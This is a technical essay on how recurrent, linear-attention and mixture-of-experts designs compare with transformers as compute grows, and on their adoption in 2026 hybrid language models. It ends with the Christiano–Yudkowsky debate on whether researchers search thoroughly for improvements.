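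Apple's conclusion that "scalability was the missing piece" for recurrent networks goes too far, because the experiment changed much more than scale. The recurrent cells replaced attention in the body of a modern transformer, with its residual connections and normalization. The designers also added a short convolution and a gated output taken from Mamba, and removed the connections between cells. The results show that an LSTM-style cell can work well in a large language model when everything around it is modern, but not how the stacked LSTMs of 2016 would have performed at that size.

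*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the plain recurrent network of 1990 and the GRU with the connections between its cells intact. Both ran step by step, again inside modern networks. The larger models had 7 billion weights, of which mixture-of-experts layers used 1.1 billion for each token, and all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The last two columns show average scores in percent.

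| Layer | Perplexity | Language tests | Finding facts in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 17.65 | 60.6 | 19.4 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 64.4 | 25.2 |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.8 | 45.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 65.2 | 41.8 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 65.2 | 37.9 |

The GRU matched the transformer on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and beat it on the language tests, but it scored 20 points lower at finding facts. Perplexity alone therefore makes the old cells look more competitive than they are. Danieli and colleagues did test recall, but only on an artificial task, where their networks scored 100 percent.

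Mishra and colleagues blame the size of the memory. Their own layer, M²RNN, keeps the nonlinear step but stores a matrix $H$ instead of a list of numbers:

$$Z_t=\tanh(H_{t-1}W+k_t v_t^{\top}),\qquad H_t=f_t\,H_{t-1}+(1-f_t)\,Z_t$$

The product $k_t v_t^{\top}$ writes a key-value pair, as in linear attention, and $f_t$ is a forget gate. To measure what each part contributes, they compared four versions with about 410 million weights:

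| Perplexity | Memory of 1,360 numbers | Memory of 86,016 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | 33.45 | 26.41 |
| Forget gate | 26.95 | 22.97 |

The plain network lacked a forget gate and a larger memory, which would have helped it almost equally. The forget gate and the key-value storage rule behind the larger memory were both in print by 2000. A researcher could have combined them then, but might not have noticed how much the larger memory helps without far more text and computing power.

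M²RNN still has to run step by step, so Mishra and colleagues recommend using it sparingly. Replacing a single layer of a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention with M²RNN lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by at most 6 percent. They doubt that ParaRNN's approach is better, because removing the connections between cells makes a network considerably less expressive and nobody can tell in advance how many rounds a new design will need. They think running the steps in order may be more efficient.

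### Newton's method and its alternatives in 2026

The number of rounds depends on how errors spread from one state to the next. If the slopes are mostly below one, an error in an early state soon fades. The dissertation *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) finds that for such predictable systems, the number of consecutive stages grows only with the square of the logarithm of the sequence length. In chaotic systems, small errors grow, and so do the products of slopes in the scan. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) describes this as unavoidable when a network learns to reproduce chaotic behavior. Danieli and colleagues limited the size of certain weights, which controls the slopes of their cells. Their networks needed three rounds because of this limit, and an unrestricted LSTM might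 need many more.

*ParaTTT* (2026) avoids building the large slope matrices. It applies to layers whose memory is itself a small neural network that keeps learning as it processes input. Once the program has an estimate of the gradients that will change this memory, the changes form a linear recurrence, so the program can compute them in parallel and refine the estimate.

*Riccati State Space Models* (2026) proposes a way to compute nonlinear recurrences in parallel without repeated rounds. The simplest Riccati recurrence has the form $h_t=(a\,h_{t-1}+b)/(c\,h_{t-1}+d)$. It is nonlinear, but two steps combine into one step of the same form, so in principle a parallel scan can compute it exactly.

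*Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) changes the order of an LSTM's computation. Its gated cells combine neighboring parts of a sequence in pairs and then combine the results, round by round, much as a parallel scan does. The network can count, track simple states and retrieve distant items in artificial languages. But it doesn't compute the same function as an LSTM that reads from left to right, so its success is weak evidence of what the 1997 design could have done.

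## Comparisons of old and new designs as compute grows

Which of two designs performs better can depend on how much compute is used to train them. In Apple's retests, the LSTM predicted text less well than the transformer at 400 million weights but slightly better at 7 billion. Researchers therefore train each design at many sizes and fit a curve to the results. They can use the curves to estimate how much less compute one design needs than another, even at budgets too large to test.

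### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute the older method needs to match the newer one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function of compute, whereas researchers have usually treated it as a single number. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute $C$, and the new method reaches it with $C/f(C)$, then the gain at $C$ is $f(C)$. If the old method stops improving with more compute before it matches the new one, the gain has no finite value.

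The usual measure of performance is the loss, which for a language model is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. It tends to fall as a power of compute:

$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The constant $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. Its coefficient $a$ sets how high the curve starts, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. If the old design has the values $a$ and $\alpha$ and the new one has $b$ and $\beta$, setting the two losses equal gives

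$$f(C)=\Big(\frac{a}{b}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the two designs have equal exponents, $C$ cancels and the gain is the same at every compute budget. Even a small difference in loss can then correspond to a large difference in compute. If both exponents are 0.05, a design whose reducible loss is 5 percent higher needs about 2.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss as the other.

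With a larger exponent for the new design, the gain grows with the budget. Suppose the reducible loss is $2x^{-0.06}$ for an old design and $2x^{-0.08}$ for a new one, where $x$ is the training compute in units of $10^{16}$ FLOPs. The formula then gives a gain of $x^{1/4}$:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Old design | New design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 2.30 | 2.40 | 0.56 |
| $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.1 |
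| $10^{20}$ | 1.15 | 0.96 | 10 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.66 | 0.46 | 100 |

The losses in the second row differ by only 0.016. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that repeating a training run with different random numbers changes the loss by about 0.02, so a researcher with that budget could not tell which design was better. The new design would look worse at $10^{15}$ FLOPs, but at $10^{24}$ the old design needs a hundred times as much compute to match the new one.

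### Early comparisons of the LSTM and the transformer

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This is consistent with LSTMs making poor use of distant text, and a test on short texts would have missed most of the difference.

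A year later, Droppo and Elibol of Amazon compared the two designs on speech in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021). They trained each network on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but its scaling exponent was 0.167, compared with 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the reducible loss therefore took about 64 times as much compute for the LSTM and 34 times for the transformer. Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake the LSTM if the trends continued. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows by about 40 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

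Other studies had found that architecture hardly affects the exponent. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues measured how loss falls with more data and found no difference in exponent between the LSTM and the recurrent highway network. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference in exponent among several designs, one of which combined LSTM and transformer parts.

### The growing gap

Gundlach and colleagues made a more detailed comparison for text, which they have since revised. They trained one-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million, and chose learning rates separately for each design. They took most of the LSTM's settings from the tuned LSTMs of Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size.

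In the current version, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's gain therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The estimates have changed between versions. The figure below for 2017 budgets is the earlier one, as given in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

| How many times more compute the old methods need | Earlier version | Current version |
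|---|---|---|
| LSTM against transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| The same, at a lower loss | 26 | 29 |
| The same, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | 91 | about 77 |
| All changes in method from 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the figure as 6,930. Both totals are well below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from hundreds of published language models.

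Most other changes made much less difference. To measure them, the team took a transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one.

| Modern choice | Gain over the older choice |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotation instead of adding fixed waves | 1.44 |
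| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler kind of normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The gains from these changes do not multiply. Four of the changes separate the team's modern transformer from one resembling the 2017 original. Multiplying their separate gains gives 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. The older transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the modern version's advantage grows by only about 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

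The team found one other change whose gain depended strongly on scale, a revised rule for dividing training compute between model size and amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model, so that with ten times the compute, a model would have five times as many weights but train on only twice as much text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that weights and text should grow at the same rate. For most amounts of training compute up to $10^{24}$ FLOPs, this correction reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

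### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were small, with final runs that took three days on eight GPUs. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per weight per token, the largest LSTM took about $10^{17}$ FLOPs to train, while Vaswani and colleagues' larger transformer took about 230 times as much in 2017. The figure of 77 therefore depends on the lines staying straight well beyond the measurements, and the total for 2023 depends on extrapolating much further.

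Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the better division of compute still accounted for most of the progress under these changes, but the size of the progress remains very uncertain.

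The LSTM was also an old design, without the improvements that researchers proposed after 2018 or the deep stack of layers that surrounds a modern recurrent cell. During training, error signals traveled back through only 32 tokens, although each stretch of text had 128. The team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. One setting had already made a large difference. Removing dropout, which LSTMs needed on the small datasets of 2017, lowered one network's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

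### The xLSTM study

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports nearly the opposite result with much larger models. Over more than four orders of magnitude of compute, a revised LSTM called xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2 for the same number of FLOPs. The study covers 380 training runs with xLSTM and 292 with the transformer. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

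The senior author is Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and three of the five authors list an affiliation with NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM software, so the transformer baseline deserves a careful check. It looks sound in one respect, since the size of the best transformer grew with the compute budget at nearly the same rate as in an independent study (an exponent of 0.575 against 0.571). However, both designs used a training recipe derived from one for xLSTM, and the ResNet experiments showed that a recipe tuned for one design can reverse a close comparison.

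xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation per layer. Updating its memory takes less computation than attention over 8,192 tokens, so an xLSTM trained on a given compute budget can have more weights. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best model at each budget, both designs fell close to a single line relating loss to model size. This suggests that xLSTM benefits from having more weights rather than from learning more per weight. With texts of 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget became considerably smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size.

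xLSTM's lead over the transformer does not appear to grow with compute. At 22 training tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient ratio for a transformer, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The transformer's exponent was also slightly higher at the four other ratios the team measured for both. If those small differences are real, xLSTM's lead shrinks by 5 to 14 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

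The study measured only loss and speed, so it doesn't show whether xLSTM shares the GRU's weakness at finding facts in a text.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies tested different networks under different conditions:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | one layer of ordinary LSTM cells | many mLSTM layers inside a modern network |
| Weights in the recurrent networks | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 80 million to 7 billion |
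| Length of each training text | 128 tokens | mostly 8,192 tokens |
| Exponent of the recurrent network | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Exponent of the transformer | 0.093 | 0.050 |

The exponents can be compared only within a column, because Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the irreducible loss before fitting their curves and Beck and colleagues did not.

The xLSTM in this study consists entirely of mLSTM layers, a form of linear attention, so its success is weak evidence about the original LSTM. The compute saved by a recurrent network's more efficient memory also depends on text length. The saving is small at 128 tokens, where attention takes little compute, and substantial at 8,192.

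Apple's networks, which put LSTM-style cells inside a modern network, caught up with the transformer as they grew, whereas the one-layer LSTMs fell further behind. The slow improvement that Gundlach and colleagues measured is therefore probably specific to LSTMs as people built them in 2017, rather than a trait of recurrent networks in general.

The choice of baseline can also create or remove apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute. The series seems to improve by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM as budgets grow. If mixture-of-experts layers reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, the series doesn't improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer with the same budget.

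### Delta-rule layers

A more closely controlled comparison comes from Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They trained a transformer, a network made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Each design had seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and five amounts of text per size. All the runs used the same data and optimizer settings. The team then fitted a formula that separates the effect of the number of weights $N$ from that of the number of training tokens $D$:

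$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With both exponents fixed at 0.22 for every design, the data coefficient $B$ was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a statistically clear difference. The transformer therefore needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to make the term containing $B$ equally small, since $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$.

Merrill and colleagues explain this by treating language as many separate skills. A design that can represent more of those skills learns more from the same text, which should lower the coefficient but leave the exponent unchanged. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their measurements agree with it.

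When the team let the exponents vary, the projected saving in tokens grew with model size. The table shows how many times more tokens the transformer would need to reach the same loss.

| Weights in each model | Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 70 billion | 1.89 | about 1.7 |

The pure Gated DeltaNet network would do worse than the transformer at 1 billion weights, where it needs 22 percent more tokens, but better at 70 billion. However, the growth in the token savings depends on differences between exponents that are too small to be statistically reliable. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.04 lower than the transformer's, with a confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. In a full-sized run, the hybrid with 7 billion weights reached the same loss as its transformer counterpart with 35 percent fewer tokens, a factor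 of about 1.5, which is close to the projected 1.7.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts layers, which are hard to train well at small sizes. They relied on earlier comparisons and assumed a constant gain of about 2x over a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token. Later evidence suggests the gain is larger and increases with compute.

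In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights. They first found good learning rates and batch sizes for each kind of network, because mixtures of experts did best with much larger batches. The mixtures' gain over dense networks rose as a power of training compute, and also rose as a smaller share of the experts ran for each token. Dividing the experts into smaller ones helped too, but only up to a point.

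For a mixture-of-experts network that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time, one scaling formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at $10^{22}$ FLOPs. A test of this prediction compared a mixture with 17.5 billion weights, of which each token uses 0.85 billion, with a dense network of 6.1 billion weights. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one large budget, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from smaller runs.

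Estimates vary widely. Forethought cites another study, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, that puts the gain at 20 with only $10^{20}$ FLOPs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense networks when $N$ counts only the weights each token uses. It also describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. The gain could still grow in practice if designers add experts as their compute budgets increase.

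### What small tests miss

A small test can point to the wrong design. If the projections are right, a pure Gated DeltaNet network would lose a comparison at 1 billion weights but win at larger scale. In 2021, a comparison of small speech networks would have favored the LSTM, which would have lost at larger scale.

Testing at several sizes helps only if the training is equally good at each. In the worked example, increasing compute tenfold from the point where the curves cross separates the two designs by 0.08 in loss. The dropout setting changed the loss of a small LSTM by 0.6, more than seven times as much. If the inventors of a new design have not yet found good settings, it can therefore look worse than an old one at every size they can train, even if its exponent is better.

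The compute available at the time also affects how much of a delay was avoidable. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer that cross at roughly $10^{13}$ FLOPs when extended far below $10^{16}$, where the fits begin. Training LeNet-5 in 1998 took about $3\times10^{12}$ FLOPs by a rough calculation. So a researcher who had thought of the transformer that year and tested it on text with a similar amount of compute might well have found that the LSTM did better.

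## Revived designs in the large language models of 2026

By late 2026, several companies had built large language models mostly out of layers with a fixed-size memory. The largest of these models is Kimi K3. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash uses the same delta-rule layer as K3, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Gated DeltaNet. Li Na (2026) gives the layer counts for both in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*.

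| Model | Release | Layers with a fixed-size memory | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 70 of 80, linear attention | 10 with full attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93, Kimi Delta Attention | 24 with full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 3 in every 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in every 4, with sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | by September 2026 | 34 of 45, Kimi Delta Attention | 11 with sparse attention |
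| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93, Kimi Delta Attention | 24 with sparse attention |

Sparse attention stores every earlier item, as full attention does, but compares the current item closely with only a selected few. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro uses a small learned component called an indexer to pick up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. With a million tokens of context, that is about one position in 500.

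Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series combines Mamba layers, which have a fixed-size memory, with a smaller number of attention layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists versions with 4 billion to 550 billion weights.

The models in the table also use mixture-of-experts layers. K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each token uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi's diagram of the delta-rule layer also includes short convolutions, so K3 combines three revived designs.

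### How a hybrid stack works

A hybrid model repeats a short pattern of layers. In K3, the pattern is three delta-rule layers followed by one full-attention layer. According to SemiAnalysis, the full-attention layers are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, with a final one at position 93.

Suppose a model is editing a long program that sets a time limit of 4,250 milliseconds near the top, and 100,000 tokens later it has to write the same number again. The delta-rule layers may still hold the information that the program has a time limit, but the exact number has probably faded or mixed with other information. The next attention layer retrieves the number from the line that set the limit. It adds the result to the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, so all later layers can use it.

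Liu Xiaoran (2026), in *混合架构用线性注意力还是滑窗注意力？*, describes how a team at Fudan University trained hybrids with 376 million to 3 billion weights to study what each of the two kinds of layer does. Attention layers without word-position markings found relevant passages far back in the text, but only roughly. The other layers favored nearby items, which limited the noise. K3 follows the same plan, since none of its layers use the usual position markings, according to Raschka.

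The Fudan team also tried replacing linear attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the hybrids with linear attention generally performed better, but the sliding-window hybrids performed better on texts longer than any used in training.

### Memory for a million tokens

*MiniMax-01* (2025) gives enough detail to work out how much memory a hybrid saves. The model comes from the Chinese company MiniMax and has 80 layers. Each of its ten full-attention layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each of those is a list of 128 numbers. If every number takes two bytes, one token needs

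$$2\times 8\times 128\times 2=4{,}096\ \text{bytes per layer}$$

For a million tokens, each full-attention layer needs 4.1 gigabytes. The other 70 layers use linear attention, and each stores 64 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers. These matrices take up 2.1 megabytes per layer however long the text is, as much as a full-attention layer needs for 512 tokens.

| Tokens in the text | Memory if all 80 layers used full attention | Memory in the hybrid |
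|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 GB | 0.19 GB |
| 100,000 | 33 GB | 4.2 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 41 GB |

MiniMax wanted the model to handle more than a million tokens on one machine with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Its 456 billion weights take up 456 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves 184 gigabytes for everything else. The hybrid's 41 gigabytes fit in that space, but the 328 gigabytes would not.

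The saving cannot exceed a factor of eight, because one layer in eight still stores every token. In K3, 24 of the 93 layers are attention layers, so the limit is about 3.9 compared with a version that uses the same attention layers throughout. These attention layers already store their keys and values in compressed form.

A hybrid saves little computation on short texts. By MiniMax's formula, a hybrid with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads needs 21 percent less arithmetic than an ordinary network of the same dimensions when training on texts of 8,192 tokens. On texts of a million tokens, it needs only about one seventh as much.

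### MiniMax's bet on linear attention

MiniMax has changed its mind about attention twice since releasing that model, and has published more about its reasons than most companies. In late 2023, Zhong Yiran, who had worked on linear attention since 2021, was looking for a company willing to try it in a very large model. According to Li, Zhong put the chance of success at close to 99 percent, while MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put it at about half. Yan went ahead, although the project would take up more than 80 percent of the company's research and development resources.

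Nobody had yet used linear attention in a model as large as MiniMax's. *MiniMax-01* dates the method to a 2016 paper by Alexandre de Brébisson and Pascal Vincent, and suggests that the leading open models had not adopted it in the nine years since because it was slow to compute. The memory at each token depends on a running sum over all earlier tokens, which GPUs handle poorly. MiniMax's version, lightning attention, divides the text into blocks, uses the ordinary attention calculation inside each block, and updates the memory only between blocks. The memory is additive, without the delta rule's correction.

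An early model with about 15 billion weights and no full attention performed almost as well as a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. In experiments on models with up to 7 billion weights, pure linear attention also did about as well as full attention on most tests but was worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. MiniMax concluded that linear attention alone was unsuitable for language models.

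Using full attention in every eighth layer solved that problem. MiniMax compared this hybrid with one that used sliding windows instead of linear attention and trained about as fast. With 3 billion weights, the linear-attention hybrid scored 98.0 on the hidden-sentence test, while the best of three sliding-window versions scored 57.9.

The hybrid also had slightly lower loss than full attention for the same training compute, though its loss fell a little more slowly as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.076 against 0.080. MiniMax then trained two mixture-of-experts models, one hybrid and one with full attention, each with 28 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training data. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight tests, including 32.2 against 28.2 on a collection of hard reasoning problems.

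Li reports that the team made about 3,700 trial training runs before committing to the full-sized model. Training began in mid-2024, and MiniMax released the model in January 2025. Later that year, it released *MiniMax-M1*, a reasoning model with the same hybrid design.

### The return to full attention

In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, which had full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led the model's initial training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model needs the answer to one question before it can look up the next. The tests MiniMax had relied on for the first model did not reveal this.

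A long document might say on one page that Ana reports to Ben and on another that Ben works in room 12. To say where Ana's manager works, the model has to find Ben first and then the room. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this is hard for a block of recurrent layers with a single attention layer. On tasks that chain lookups together, the memory such a block needs grows at least with the square root of the problem's size, however many recurrent layers it has, so a problem 100 times as large needs at least roughly ten times as much memory. The paper proposes letting the attention layer search the stored text several times in a row.

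That proof covers one block, whereas MiniMax's hybrid had ten attention layers and could in principle make one lookup in each. The theory makes the weakness plausible but doesn't show that the whole model had to fail.

MiniMax found a way to fix the weakness in small models. It designed new tests for multi-hop reasoning and improved the hybrid until its performance on them seemed to match that of full attention. Sun still worried that the new tests might stop predicting real performance at larger scale, or that the hybrid had other weaknesses nobody had noticed. Checking would have taken a great deal of compute, which the hybrid was meant to save.

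Sun also listed practical obstacles. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors, which had caused serious trouble in training M1. Software for running it was less mature, and it was unclear how to combine it with common methods for speeding up text generation.

MiniMax has not published scores that show how much worse the linear-attention hybrid was. The comparisons in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) are between full attention and a sliding-window hybrid:

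| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a language explained in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The first three rows show that standard tests can easily miss a large difference. But MiniMax made these hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention. Sun found that the attention heads that search distant text emerge early in such a model's training, and that later training hardly changes which heads do this. The scores may therefore understate what a hybrid can do if it is trained as one from the start.

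Xiaomi found the opposite in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). A hybrid whose windows covered only 128 tokens did better on difficult reasoning tests than a version with full attention throughout. It needed one small addition, a learned setting that lets an attention head give little weight to every token in its window. Xiaomi's result and the Kimi Linear comparison are good evidence that hybrids do not always reason worse. MiniMax's linear attention also lacked the delta rule, so its problems are weaker evidence about K3's layers than about additive memories.

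### Sparse attention in M3

MiniMax dropped full attention again with M3 in June 2026. Customers increasingly used its models as agents, which work through many steps and accumulate search results, code and error messages. Full attention required more computation with every step. This time MiniMax chose sparse attention instead of a fixed-size memory.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. An indexer compares the current token with every earlier one, using much less arithmetic than full attention, and gives each block the score of its best-matching token. The layer then applies ordinary attention to 16 blocks, always including the most recent one, so it attends to at most 2,048 tokens.

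For a text of $N$ tokens, the sizes they used imply that sparse attention reduces the arithmetic by a factor of

$$\frac{16{,}384\,N}{512\,N+67{,}108{,}864}$$

The term $512N$ is the indexer's computation, and the constant is the computation needed to attend to the chosen blocks. The factor is 1.9 for 8,192 tokens and 28.4 for about a million. It cannot exceed 32, because the indexer still scores every earlier token.

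Lai and colleagues tested the method on models with 109 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The sparse model scored 38.8 on a test of knowledge and reasoning and 77.5 on retrieval from texts of 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.5 and 75.0 for full attention. A second model, which they converted to sparse attention late in training, was about 2 points worse at ranking and using retrieved documents in texts of 128,000 tokens. They list the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as a problem to work on.

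Sparse attention reduces computation but not storage, since any earlier token might be needed later. Delta-rule layers reduce both but cannot retrieve everything exactly, so Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and K3.1 Pro combine the two. Three quarters of their layers are delta-rule layers, whose storage does not grow with the text, and the rest use sparse attention. MiniCPM-SALA had already combined lightning attention with sparse attention in February 2026.

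M3 has no linear attention, but MiniMax kept mixture-of-experts layers throughout. The mixture of experts has therefore been the most consistently used of the revived designs in these models. M2 has 229.9 billion weights and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token.

### Why companies adopt these designs

A company that trains a model with trillions of weights loses a great deal of money if the architecture fails, so the delta rule's use in K3 is stronger evidence of its value than a good result in a small experiment. Alibaba's repeated use of Gated DeltaNet is also evidence, because the company could have dropped it after seeing how earlier models performed. Moonshot AI's decision to keep all 69 delta-rule layers in K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence. That model came out about three months after K3, and replacing those layers would probably have required much more training than changing the other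 24.

Much of the value of these designs is that they use less compute. Sun describes the development of more efficient kinds of attention as "a race to save compute" and doubts that anyone would bother with them if compute were unlimited. Saving compute may not be the only benefit, since Olmo Hybrid also needed less training text than its transformer counterpart. But the companies mostly explain their designs by the compute that long texts require. MiniMax presents M3's attention as a way to extend the model's context to a million tokens, and reports that each token at that length takes one twentieth of the compute that the previous generation needed.

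Kimi likewise credits delta-rule layers and a technique called prefix caching with helping to keep K3's price low. With prefix caching, when a user sends a long conversation back with one new message, the server can reuse what it computed for the earlier part. This is simple with full attention, because the stored keys and values for the first 10,000 tokens don't change when more text follows. A delta-rule memory changes as text is added, so the server has to save copies of it at useful points. In 2025, Sun had called prefix caching an unsolved problem for linear attention. By July 2026, Kimi had written software for it and was charging $0.30 per million input tokens when it could reuse earlier work and $3.00 when it could not. Kimi reports that more than 90 percent of the input in coding work qualifies for the lower price, which brings the average below $0.60.

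More companies use these layers than have tested them independently. GLM-5.3-Flash takes its delta-rule layer from Moonshot AI and its sparse attention from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. Moonshot AI adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for K3.1 Pro, and K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use the same compressed form of mixture-of-experts layer. Kimi Linear, K3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash all have about three fixed-memory layers for every attention layer. That ratio may be close to the best one, but companies may also have copied it to avoid running thousands of trials like MiniMax's.

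All of this evidence comes from models whose makers publish the architecture. Raschka's gallery covered 102 models in September 2026, but not GPT-5, GPT-6, or any Claude or Gemini model. Kimi acknowledged when it released K3 that the model was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether those two models use delta-rule or Mamba layers, so the most capable models may or may not rely on revived memory designs.

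## What the delays imply about how thoroughly researchers search

Companies now build language models with trillions of weights from designs that few people used for decades. The delay may mean that AI researchers search carelessly and leave good designs unused, or that they search well and adopted each design about as soon as it was worth using.

### The case for a thorough search

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI would transform the world suddenly or over several years. Much of their disagreement was about how often someone finds a large improvement that everybody else has missed.

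Christiano argued that such finds become rare as a field grows. Things that people have spent little money on are easier to improve, whereas the leading projects in a crowded field "have picked the low hanging fruit". A single team may get nowhere until it hears of the right trick, but when many teams compete, the leaders probably know the trick already. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* applies the argument to business, saying that if a trivial change would make an AI company's product ten times better, the company will make it.

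The claim allows for large jumps in neglected areas. Christiano attributed AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Later that month, Christiano said it would be surprising if one clever idea in a crowded field helped more than using four times as much compute, and that this rough limit would shrink over time.

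Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussions, agreed. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, their separate advances average out into fairly steady progress. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he cites the research group AI Impacts, which collected data on many technologies to look for sudden jumps. Nuclear weapons were one of the most extreme cases, and they came from the country with the most money to spend.

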